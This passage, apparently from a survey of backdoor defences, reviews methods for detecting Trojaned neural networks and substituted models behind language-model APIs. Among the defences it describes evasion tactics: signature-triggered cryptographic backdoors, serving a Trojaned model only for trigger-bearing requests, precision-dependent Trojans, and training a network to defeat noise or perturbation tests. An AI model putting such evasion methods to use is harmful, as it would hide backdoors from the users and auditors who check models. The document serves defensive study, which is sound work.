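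The method also flags harmless changes. The compressed network in the table takes up a quarter of the space and loses about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the owner may well have agreed to that. He et al. acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so an owner who sees a mismatch still has to find out what changed. The owner also has to compute new samples after every update.

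A deployed model can match the trusted copy on every query tested and still have been tampered with. Sensitive samples, like any other efficiently chosen queries, will miss the signature-based Trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues. The search for sensitive samples relies on small changes to the weights having small but visible effects, whereas this Trojan has no effect unless the input contains a valid signature.

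A trustworthy comparison of the two models would reveal the added signature check if it covered everything that runs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version that pairs an ordinary classifier with a separate circuit. The circuit checks the image for a hidden message and signature, and replaces the classifier's answer if they are valid. The classifier's own weights need not change, so the owner would have to compare the surrounding program too.

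### Which language model is the service running?

Many companies sell access to open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights. A customer can run the published model, or rent it from someone they trust, and compare it with what the company provides. The usual worry is that the provider might cut costs by quantising the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by answering with a cheaper model. But a comparison may also detect retraining that planted a Trojan.

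Comparing individual answers no longer works, because a language model normally chooses each token at random, according to probabilities that it computes. The same model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. They collect answers to the same prompts from the published model and from the service, and measure the distance between the two collections:

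$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of answers from the published model and the service, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the published model, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service. The function $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers match as often between the sources as within each one, and the distance is close to zero. If the service runs a different model, there are usually fewer matches between the sources.

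Random sampling produces some distance between two collections of outputs even when the models are identical. To measure how much, Gao and colleagues draw 1,000 pairs of collections from the published model alone. They flag the service only if its distance from the published model is larger than nearly all of these distances. This sets the false-alarm rate in advance, at 5% in their simulations.

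With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference when there is one. The test was much weaker when the only difference was that the service stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A Trojan planted by fine-tuning might therefore be detectable without its trigger, although Gao and colleagues did not test any Trojans.

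"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Answers from one company's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama differed from the original's about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The test doesn't show why a service differs, and a badly implemented setting can have the same effect as a substitution.

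### Numerical differences and false alarms

Even if the service is asked always to choose the most probable token, a tester may still need statistics to compare its outputs with those of a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues tried this setting with 100 prompts on two models, and no service's outputs exactly matched those of their own copy.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain that computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. That order changes with the hardware, the software and the number of requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too. They cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most probable token, and still produced 80 different answers.

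He et al. reported no false alarms for sensitive samples, but only because they assumed that an intact model always gives the same output. Samples close to the boundary between two classes are probably also the most likely to change label when the service uses different hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by having the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. The tester runs the trusted copy on the provider's answer and checks whether it would have chosen the same token at each position. More than 98% of tokens match when both run the same model. For the others, the method measures how much more the trusted copy favoured its own token. Rounding differences seldom change the choice unless the two tokens were nearly tied, so a large gap suggests that something else is different. With 300 tokens, the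 method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999.

The tester still has to decide how much variation to accept. When Karvonen and colleagues treated two types of graphics processor as equally acceptable, the range of legitimate results widened, and a small change in the randomness setting became harder to detect on one of the two models they tested.

Honest providers also differ in ways unrelated to rounding. They set how random the answers are, penalise repetition and add standing instructions, often without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test on a range of such settings. It measures how improbable each answer is under the named model, adjusts for any shift common to all the answers, and counts those that remain very improbable. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

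### Providers that substitute only some answers

This caution makes substitution harder to detect, especially when a provider uses the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the distance test flagged the mixture no more often than its false-alarm rate. *API-TAIL* reports that an adapted version of the same test, calibrated to accept the full range of honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

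With the same number of requests, the newer method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

An attacker who controls the service could use an altered model only for requests that contain the trigger. All of the tester's prompts would then reach the genuine model, so comparing its answers with the trusted copy's could not reveal the Trojan. This attack requires none of the cryptography used in the signature-based attack.

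*KBF* (2026) compares a service's answers with those of the model it names, using questions about facts that the model can only just recall. In experiments, it detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms on unchanged models. In an audit of 28 services that resell access to other companies' models, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they named. The test is designed to identify the model despite changes in how a service presents it. It may be less useful for detecting a Trojan, because someone who retrains a model to react to a trigger could leave most of its factual knowledge intact.

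### When there is no trusted copy

With a cryptographic proof, a customer can verify that a provider ran the right model without trusting the provider, but the provider has to cooperate. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system that takes up to 15 minutes to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Of the checks the paper reviews, the distance test of Gao and colleagues is the only one a customer can run alone. If the model's weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

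In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model with a counterpart to sensitive samples. They use prompts on which two or more tokens are tied for most probable as the first token of the answer. A small change to the weights can break the tie. The customer can find such prompts without access to the weights by setting the randomness as low as possible, sending many short prompts three times each, and keeping those that receive different answers.

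The customer then records 50 answers to each of these prompts and later compares them with a few new ones. Chance can cause false alarms here too. If two tokens are exactly tied, three new answers will all be the same one time in four, so a rule that flagged any missing token would be wrong at least that often. Chauvin and colleagues reduce the error by averaging over five prompts. In tests on nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competitor that also used only the answers reached 0.88 and cost $67. The new method could often detect even a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87.

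Monitoring of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model. However, if a service was already running a Trojaned model when monitoring began, its answers would stay the same and the customer would receive no warning.

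## Checking a written property by counting and by proof

A defender without a trusted copy of the model can write down a property and check whether the model satisfies it. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program or circuit behaves. It usually checks whether any input violates the property, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the model doesn't satisfy it.

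For a neural network, that answer can be uninformative, because training produces a function that is right on most inputs but not all. Suppose a defender suspects that a white square in the corner makes a digit classifier answer 7. Even a clean network will answer 7 for some images with the square, if only because some of them show sevens. The defender learns more by counting how many images with the square get that answer. If nearly all of them do, whatever digit they show, the square is acting as a trigger.

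### How NPAQ counts inputs

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces NPAQ, a tool that estimates how many inputs satisfy a property, an approach called quantitative verification. NPAQ works on binarized networks, in which the weights between layers are +1 or −1 and each hidden neuron has only two possible outputs. Engineers use such networks on small devices with little memory. They suit NPAQ because a logical formula can describe them exactly.

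A neuron in a binarized network adds up its inputs, reversing the sign of those with weight −1, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. In one example from the paper, a neuron has three inputs with weight +1 and switches on when $x_1+x_2+x_3 \geq -0.87$, where each $x_i$ is +1 for a white pixel and −1 for a black one. If $b_i$ is 1 for white and 0 for black, then $x_i=2b_i-1$ and the condition becomes $b_1+b_2+b_3 \geq 1.065$. Since the sum is a whole number, the neuron switches on exactly when at least two of the three pixels are white. NPAQ writes every neuron as a condition of this kind and then translates the conditions into a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not".

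The translation adds variables for intermediate results. If one of them could be either true or false for the same image, a plain count would include that image twice. NPAQ avoids this by counting only the distinct settings of the pixel variables, and Baluta and colleagues prove that this gives the same count as the original property.

They also prove that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. NPAQ therefore estimates the number of solutions. It adds random conditions, for example that an odd number of pixels in some randomly chosen set must be white. Each condition removes about half of the solutions, and once only a few remain, a standard solver can list them. If ten solutions remain after 80 conditions, the estimate is $10 \times 2^{80}$. Repeating the procedure with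 new random conditions makes the estimate more reliable.

Let $|R(\varphi)|$ be the true number of solutions of the formula $\varphi$, and let $r$ be the estimate. NPAQ guarantees that

$$\Pr\left[\frac{|R(\varphi)|}{1+\varepsilon} \leq r \leq (1+\varepsilon)\,|R(\varphi)|\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

The user chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. At the default values of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true value. In a test on a different property, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 made the estimation take about 16 times as long but barely changed the estimates.

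### Counting the images on which a trigger works

For a Trojan, let $M$ be the set of pixels that the trigger occupies, $t_j$ the trigger's value at pixel $j$, and $\ell$ the target class. The formula for a network $f$ is

$$\varphi(x,y) = \big(y=f(x)\big) \wedge \big(x_j=t_j \text{ for all } j\in M\big) \wedge \big(y=\ell\big)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". A solution is an image that contains the trigger and that the network assigns to the target. Dividing the number of solutions by the number of possible images with the trigger gives a kind of attack success rate, but one that covers every possible image instead of a test set.

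Baluta and colleagues shrank the MNIST collection of handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white. They planted Trojans in networks of four designs, with five target digits for each design, which made 20 models. They saved each model after 1, 10 and 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and gave NPAQ 24 hours for each of the 60 snapshots. NPAQ finished 55, and the other five were all snapshots of the largest design, which has 51,410 parameters.

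One of these models has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and a target class of 9. After 30 epochs, the trigger worked on 77.70% of the test images. According to NPAQ, it worked on only 0.19% of all possible triggered inputs.

Both figures can be right because they cover different images. The trigger fixes four of the 100 pixels, and the other 96 can form $2^{96}$ patterns, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Nearly all of these look like television static. A million images of digits would be about one in $10^{23}$ of the patterns, so the trigger could work on every digit or on none without visibly changing the 0.19%. Training taught the network to answer 9 for digits with the trigger, but the training images included no static. The network's answers to static are a by-product of its weights, and here were rarely 9.

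The two figures can move in opposite directions. Between the tenth and thirtieth epochs, this model's success rate on test images rose from 61.85% to 77.70%, while the share of all triggered inputs on which the trigger worked fell from 12.11% to 0.19%. In a model of the largest design with target 5, the trigger worked on 25.39% of all triggered inputs but only 11.96% of test images.

For most defenders, the test-image figure matters more, because an attacker trying to fool a digit reader will probably send it digits. A very low count does not show that a Trojan is harmless. Baluta and colleagues suggest giving more weight to more likely images, but leave this to future work.

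They say they count, rather than sample random images, because they need to measure very rare events. But the smallest share in this experiment was 0.15%. A tester could paste the trigger into 10,000 random patterns and estimate a share of that size to within a factor of 1.8 more than nine times out of ten. This would take seconds, whereas NPAQ often took hours.

NPAQ cannot discover a Trojan, because the user has to know the trigger's pixels, its position and the target to write the formula. Running it on every candidate trigger is not feasible for ordinary images, since even a small patch can take too many forms. The tool can measure a Trojan that someone has already found, or help to confirm that retraining has removed it. Surveys nevertheless list it among detection methods.

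### Proving that no small trigger exists

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) treats the pixels of a trigger patch as unknowns. The user specifies the patch's size, the target class and a success rate $\theta$. The method then tries to show that no patch of that size, whatever its position and pixel values, makes the network assign a share $\theta$ or more of a chosen population of test images to the target class. The patch replaces the pixels it covers, and its content and position must be the same on every image. A certified network may still have a patch that works slightly less often than $\theta$.

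Reasoning about thousands of images together would be too slow. Pham and Sun instead draw $K$ images at random, try to prove that no single patch works on all of them, and repeat this with new random sets. A patch with success rate $\theta$ would work on all $K$ images with probability $\theta^K$, which is 0.59 for $\theta=0.9$ and $K=5$. If such a patch existed, at most 41% of the random sets could be free of a working patch. The method therefore certifies the network if there is strong evidence that the true share of sets without one is higher than 41%.

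A sequential test weighs the evidence after each set and stops when it is strong enough. With Pham and Sun's error settings, the test needs at least 95 sets, even if the method proves every set free of a working patch. One small network needed 95 sets for target 0 and 188 for target 2. The method proves its verdict on each set, but the certificate for the whole network is statistical.

With $K=1$ the method would usually fail, because some patch can often push a single image into the target class. Larger sets are easier to prove free of a working patch, but each proof is weaker evidence, since even a good trigger often fails on one image out of many. With $K=10$, the minimum rises from 95 sets to 150.

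### How the proof covers every patch at once

The method checks a set of images using abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. A patch of three by three pixels has 676 possible positions on a 28-by-28 image. At each position, the method lets the nine covered pixels take any value from black to white and keeps the other pixels fixed. It passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. If the target's highest score is below another class's lowest score, no patch at that position can work on that image. One such image rules out the position for the whole set. Otherwise, a solver checks whether the same nine pixel values could work on all the images.

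The ranges always include every score the network can produce, but they may also include impossible ones. Suppose the patch is one pixel with value $p$ between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute $a=\max(0,p-0.5)$ and $b=\max(0,0.5-p)$. The target class scores $a+b$, and a rival class always scores 0.7. Since $a$ and $b$ are never both positive, the target's score never exceeds 0.5 and the rival always wins. But each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 0.5, so adding the ranges gives a maximum target score of 1, which doesn't rule out a win for the target.

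Pham and Sun use a more precise technique called DeepPoly, which also tracks how each neuron's output depends on the previous layer. Here it gives $a \leq 0.5p$ and $b \leq 0.5-0.5p$. Adding the two cancels the terms in $p$, so $a+b \leq 0.5$ and the target cannot win. In larger networks some imprecision remains and accumulates from layer to layer, until the method can no longer prove some true statements.

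When the proof fails, the solver may return pixel values for a possible trigger. Because the ranges are imprecise, these values may not be a real trigger, so the method tests them on the images. If they don't work, it searches for a trigger by optimisation. If it finds a patch that works on the whole set, it measures the patch's success rate on all the test images and declares the network unsafe if the rate reaches $\theta$. If it can establish neither safety nor a working trigger, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a Trojan.

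### Results on handwritten digits

Pham and Sun first tried the check for a single set of images on 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits. For each network and each of the ten possible targets, they asked whether any three-by-three-pixel patch could make the network assign all of the first 100 test images to the target, leaving out images that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target. They proved that no such patch existed in 455 of the 510 cases. The 45 smallest networks took between 14 seconds and nearly six hours. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons took about four hours.

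A network could pass this check and still contain a very effective Trojan, because a patch with a 95% success rate has only about a 1% chance of working on every one of 90 randomly chosen images.

The full method, which tests for a stated success rate, is much slower, so Pham and Sun applied it to only six networks. The largest had five hidden layers of 50 neurons each and about 50,000 parameters. With $\theta=0.9$ and $K=5$, they certified three networks for all ten targets and a fourth for nine. The average time per target for these four ranged from 32 minutes to almost eight hours. One of the other two networks, which also had five hidden layers, reached the ten-hour limit on every target.

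Certifying the absence of weaker triggers takes longer. At $\theta=0.8$, the minimum number of sets rises from 95 to 155, and verification ran out of time on every target for two of the three networks with five hidden layers. At this setting, the method also found natural Trojans for two targets in a small clean network.

Pham and Sun then poisoned 45 networks, using a white square as the trigger. The attack reached an 80% success rate in 33 of them, and the method recovered the square in all 33, in about 50 seconds on average. However, they ran the search only on images where they knew the planted trigger worked, which made the task easier.

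### Using existing verification programs

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses general-purpose neural network verifiers. For one image, one patch position and one label, the verifier either finds patch pixel values that make the model give the image that label or proves that none exist. VPN then tests any patch it finds on the other test images. If the patch fails on more than a permitted number $k$ of them, VPN excludes those exact pixel values and searches for others. If it finds no trigger starting from $k+1$ different images, it classifies the model as free of poisoning.

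This procedure is weak because excluding one set of pixel values leaves countless others that are almost the same. VPN therefore stops any search that reaches a time limit and proceeds as if no trigger existed, so a clean verdict that depends on such a search isn't a proof.

In practice, Sun and colleagues used VPN to find triggers. On a Trojaned traffic-sign network with 139,515 parameters, VPN took 85 minutes to find a patch that made the network classify more than 30% of the test images as "turn right", the attacker's target. The same patch worked on 60% of images in a 494,251-parameter network trained on the same poisoned data.

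For models that are too large to verify, Sun and colleagues propose training a small model on the same data, analysing it, and testing the large model with any trigger found. This can expose a Trojan, but a proof that the small model has none does not by itself apply to the large one. VPN also found a natural Trojan, a patch that made a clean digit classifier label 57.3% of images as 2.

### Guaranteeing that an alarm will sound

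*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead proves that its detector will catch any Trojan that meets a stated condition. The detector adds random noise to one image from each class many times, records the network's predictions and averages them over the images. A clean network still assigns most noisy images to their own classes, so no class dominates the average. If the network has a Trojan whose trigger is faint and still works under noise, the noise pushes many images into the target class. The detector compares the largest class share in the average with the largest shares from clean models that the defender trains on a small dataset.

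Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $s$ the largest share that the detector tolerates. Let $\Delta$ be the greatest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen images, and $\pi$ the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that still reach the target. Detection is certain if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For example, if $\sigma=1$, $s=0.3$ and $\pi=0.9$, the trigger must move the images by less than 1.8. A fainter or more robust trigger is easier to guarantee against.

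Xiang and colleagues tested faint random triggers that changed images by at most 0.75. The guarantee covered 98% of the Trojaned networks for traffic signs, 84% for house numbers, 98% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 40% for the harder TinyImageNet photographs. False-alarm rates were 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%, respectively. These tasks are larger than those handled by proofs of absence, but the triggers were very faint. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes an image by about 1.7 on the same scale, so the guarantee would usually not cover a visible sticker. If the detector raises no alarm, the defender can rule out only Trojans that meet the condition.

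### Formal verification by 2026

The most recent work on patches, *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), removes the need to check every position separately. It divides the image into groups of four pixels and treats the choice of group as another unknown. It then replaces the exact problem with an easier one that allows every change the attacker could make and some others, so a proof for the easier problem also holds for the original. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and images of only 5 by 5 pixels, this cut verification time from 116 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

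On full-size MNIST digits, the method proved for 91% of 100 images that no permitted change could push the image into a specified wrong class. The network, trained to resist adversarial examples, again had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For a similarly trained network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the figure was 69%.

Nakagawa and colleagues study adversarial patches, not Trojans, but their result also limits what a trigger can do. If 91% of the images cannot be attacked by any permitted change, a trigger of that kind can succeed on at most 9% of the images. A low figure in place of 91% would not show that a trigger exists, because the remaining images may each need a different patch. The 91% result also covers only slight changes, in which a group of pixels changes by a distance of at most 0.1. Turning four black pixels white is a change of 2, so an ordinary white-square trigger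 would fall far outside this limit.

| Work | What it can establish | Trigger | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluta and colleagues | How many triggered inputs reach the target | Known in advance, four pixels | 51,410 parameters, binarized |
| Pham and Sun | No trigger reaches a stated success rate | Any patch of 3 by 3 pixels | About 50,000 parameters |
| Sun and colleagues | A working trigger exists | Small square patch | 139,515 parameters |
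| Nakagawa and colleagues | No permitted change gives an image a specified wrong class | Slight change to four neighbouring pixels | About 100,000 parameters |

The networks in the 2026 work are about as small as those of 2022. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 50,000 times larger than the largest network in the table. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, calls rigorous proofs for very large models a "grand challenge". It suggests proving statements about separate blocks of a network and then combining those statements.

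There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares the search for a trigger with robustness verification, which asks whether any permitted change to an input alters the model's answer. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample to robustness, but a candidate trigger is harder to confirm because it has to work on every input in a given region.

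Wurm proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which places it one level above robustness verification in the standard ranking of computational problems. The theorem covers triggers that occupy known pixels and take values from a finite list. It implies that no complete method can work with only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, relative to the size of the problem, unless levels of the ranking collapse into one another, which most complexity theorists doubt.

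The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Pham and Sun also avoid part of the difficulty by considering a finite set of test images and checking a candidate trigger by running the network on each. As a result, their certificate covers only the success rate on images like those in the test set.

### Why scale and the choice of property remain obstacles

DeepPoly's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the width of the widest layer, so a network ten times as wide can take a thousand times as long. Pham and Sun's method also repeats the calculation for each patch position. A small patch has 49,284 possible positions in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 676 in an image of a digit. More computing power alone may not be enough, because the ranges tend to become less precise as networks get deeper, which makes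 the answer "unknown" more often.

Even a much faster verifier would check only the property it was given. Pham and Sun explain how to extend their verifier to some other triggers. If a Trojan affects only one source class, the user can restrict the test images to that class. For an irregular trigger, the user can check a square large enough to contain it, although the proof is then more likely to fail. The verifier can also handle a trigger that is blended into the image if the user knows the strength of the blend.

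Reflections are much harder to specify, since the user would have to say where the reflection appears in each image. Rain and the colour of a car pose the same problem, because nobody has a formula for which pixels change and how. The signature-based Trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues needs a different change for each input, so a proof about fixed patches does not apply to it.

A broader property, such as "no small change to the input may change the answer", would cover more triggers but would also reject correct models. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 should change the answer. It also notes that robustness proofs do not protect against triggers that are physical objects or types of scene.

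A proof can also fail to hold for the deployed model if the verifier and the deployed software do arithmetic differently. The 2025 paper *No Soundness in the Real World* constructs Trojans that respond to the computing environment instead of the input. For example, a Trojan can change the predicted class when the network runs with 32-bit numbers but not at another precision.

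## Probing a model with noise, perturbations and learned test inputs

A defender who can't describe the trigger can still look for its side effects. Training a network to respond to a trigger often changes its responses to other inputs too, especially inputs unlike those in a normal test set. Several detection methods therefore feed the model random static, slightly altered photographs or artificial patterns, and compare its outputs with how clean models usually respond. These methods need examples of how models of the same kind respond, and the number of example models required ranges from one or two to thousands. They don't need a trusted copy or a written property.

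### Confident answers to random noise

Erichson and colleagues, whose poisoned networks gave overconfident answers to random noise, turned this symptom into a test. The tester generates images in which every colour value is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network gives each image a probability for every class, and the tester counts how often the highest of these exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The result is the titration score:

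$$T_\sigma^\gamma=\frac{\text{number of noise images whose highest class probability exceeds }\gamma}{\text{number of noise images}}$$

The name "titration" comes from chemistry, where it means adding a solution little by little until a reaction occurs. The tester raises the noise level $\sigma$ step by step and plots the score, which rises slowly for a clean network and usually rises sharply towards 1 for a Trojaned one. Adding the noise to real photographs gives nearly the same curves as using noise alone, so the test needs no real data.

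The confident answers tend to favour the attacker's target class. In a small four-class example, Erichson and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to images from the three non-target classes and averaged the class scores over 200 repetitions. The clean network's scores barely changed, while the Trojaned network's scores shifted towards the target class, which they describe as a "sink".

Weak noise can't cause this drift. When $\sigma$ is small, each class score changes almost in proportion to the noise, so the increases and decreases cancel out on average. Strong noise can cause it because neurons don't respond in proportion to their inputs. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, z-1)$, where $z$ is how strongly an image matches the trigger, and noise gives $z$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.1$, $z$ almost never reaches 1, so the output stays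 at zero. At $\sigma=10$, $z$ is often far above 1 and about as often far below it, but the output is zero for all the low values. The average output is therefore about 3.5, which raises the target's score.

Neurons that recognise ordinary objects react to noise in the same way. But a trigger has to outweigh all the evidence for the correct class, so the neurons that detect it probably have an unusually strong effect on the target class's score. This plausibly explains the sink, but it doesn't prove that every Trojan produces one.

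For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=10$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the clean network's score, the share of noise images it answers confidently, was 18.9%. Five networks whose trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch scored between 93.6% and 99.9%. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 lowered the clean network's score to 0.6%, but the Trojaned networks still scored at least 89.0%. Another fifteen networks, whose trigger was a watermark across the whole image, all scored 100%, including several in which the trigger worked only about 83% of the time.

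The weakest result came from a PyramidNet, another image classifier design, trained on photographs in 100 classes. With class 3 as the target, it scored 43.6%, compared with 0.3% for the clean version. Two PyramidNets with other target classes scored 99.9%, so the size of the effect can depend on which class the attacker picks. Every test took less than two seconds, while Erichson and colleagues put the time for Neural Cleanse, the trigger search, at about 1.3 hours per network.

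### Only five clean networks

The experiments covered 35 Trojaned networks but only five clean ones, one for each combination of dataset and design. Five networks are too few to estimate the test's false alarm rate. Even a test that wrongly flagged 45% of clean networks would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the five.

Erichson and colleagues also chose $\sigma$ after plotting the curves, at a point where the clean and Trojaned networks were far apart. The values were 4, 6, 10, 30 and 100, depending on the dataset and design. A buyer with one suspect network has no second curve to compare and could easily pick a $\sigma$ at which clean and Trojaned networks score similarly. Training a few clean networks of the same design would help, but a buyer who could do that might not need to buy the model.

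Clean networks also differ among themselves. When Erichson and colleagues tested a clean ResNet at several points during training, its score rose with the noise early in training but was steadier later. A clean network whose training ended too soon could therefore look suspicious.

A larger experiment, which used noise differently, gave much less encouraging results. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) fed random patterns to thousands of clean and Trojaned networks and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart by their outputs. With one, five or ten patterns, the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.94 for networks that read handwritten digits, but only between 0.50 and 0.68 for networks that classify colour images.

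This doesn't refute the titration score. Kolouri and colleagues used at most ten patterns, kept them within the normal range of pixel values, and did not count high-confidence predictions. Each of their Trojans also affected only one source class, whereas those of Erichson and colleagues affected every class, which probably makes a network more likely to classify noisy inputs as the target class. The result does show that a network's responses to a few random images may not reveal a Trojan.

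An attacker who knows about the noise test can prepare for it by training the network to give every class a similar probability when the input is noise. Erichson and colleagues tested only popular attacks, none of which included this step.

### Perturbations that work on other images

*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) starts from real images and looks for small changes that make the network change its answer. In a clean network, the most effective change usually depends on the image. For example, changing the answer from shirt to coat takes different pixels than changing it from sandal to boot. In a Trojaned network, the trigger works on many images, so a search on one image is likely to find a change that resembles the trigger, which will then work on other images too.

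The defender needs white-box access and a small set of clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$. For each image $x_j$, an optimiser adjusts the pixels step by step to make the network's original answer less likely, within a limit on the total change. This gives a perturbation $\delta_j$. The defender then adds every perturbation to every image and calculates two shares. The fool rate is the share of all $n^2$ combinations in which the answer changes:

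$$FR=\frac{\#\{(i,j):\ f(x_i+\delta_j)\neq f(x_i)\}}{n^2}$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class and $\#$ stands for the number of combinations that meet the condition. The fool concentration is the largest share that changes to any single class:

$$FC=\max_k \frac{\#\{(i,j):\ f(x_i+\delta_j)=k \text{ and } f(x_i)\neq k\}}{n^2}$$

With 20 images there are 400 combinations. If the answer changes in 240 of them and 200 of those changes are to class 9, the fool rate is 0.6 and the fool concentration is 0.5.

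For a simple trigger, the transfer is easy to explain. If a flat boundary in the space of pixel values separates all triggered images from all clean ones, moving any clean image across it should produce the target class. Huster and Ekwedike designed two triggers to test whether perturbations also transfer when no such boundary exists. One flips three pixels around their average brightness, so bright pixels become dark and dark pixels become bright. The other flips a single pixel in a way that leaves its overall distribution within each class unchanged.

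They planted these and two simpler triggers in small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The two clean networks had a fool rate of 8% and fool concentrations of 2% and 3%. In the eight Trojaned networks, the fool rate ranged from 30% to 81% and the fool concentration from 15% to 77%. The flipping triggers produced some of the highest values.

### Results on the TrojAI networks

TrojAI provided a larger test, with networks that classify artificial traffic signs. Some triggers were coloured polygons, and others were Instagram filters that change the look of the whole image. Changing a few pixels can imitate a polygon but not a filter, so Huster and Ekwedike added a second search that adjusts a small image filter instead of individual pixels. They measured the fool concentration at many perturbation strengths and combined the results in a simple classifier, which they calibrated on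 a quarter of TrojAI's example networks. A high fool concentration should only count as evidence of a Trojan, so they removed any measurement whose high values the classifier treated as evidence of a clean network.

| AUC on TrojAI test networks | Polygon triggers | Filter triggers | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.87 | none used | none used |
| Round 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Round 3 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

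An AUC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen Trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 85% of the time. An AUC at this level is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but too low to clear a model for safety-critical use. TrojAI also judged each detector's probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.69. The goal was 0.347. The method scored 0.35 on the polygon triggers of round 3 and between 0.40 and 0.50 on everything else.

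For polygon triggers, the method needed only one clean and one Trojaned network for calibration to reach an average AUC above 0.8 in all three rounds. It needed more examples, between 4 and 32, to assign probabilities good enough for a cross-entropy of 0.5.

Results varied more when the method was calibrated on one round and tested on another. AUCs then ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, averaging 0.76, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 in the same experiment when both steps used the same round. The second and third rounds each included 22 network designs, so the method can work across some variety of designs. Huster and Ekwedike also tested CIFAR-10 networks, half of them with a filter trigger. They obtained an AUC of 0.84, or 0.92 with only the filter search, but they tested only ten networks, too few to make either figure very reliable.

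A Trojan that affects only one source class should be harder to detect this way. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the optimiser finds the trigger whenever it starts from an image of the source class. Those images supply a tenth of the perturbations, and each perturbation works on a tenth of the images, so the trigger accounts for only 1% of all pairs of perturbation and image. The clean clothing classifiers had fool concentrations above 1%. A defender could avoid the problem by running the test on one class at a time, though this takes more runs and more images per class.

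None of the networks in these experiments was trained to evade the method. An attacker could try to do this by penalising transferable perturbations during training. Doing so without weakening the trigger might be hard, because the trigger is itself a transferable perturbation, but the attacker only needs to stop the defender's search from finding the trigger.

### Cassandra's trained detector

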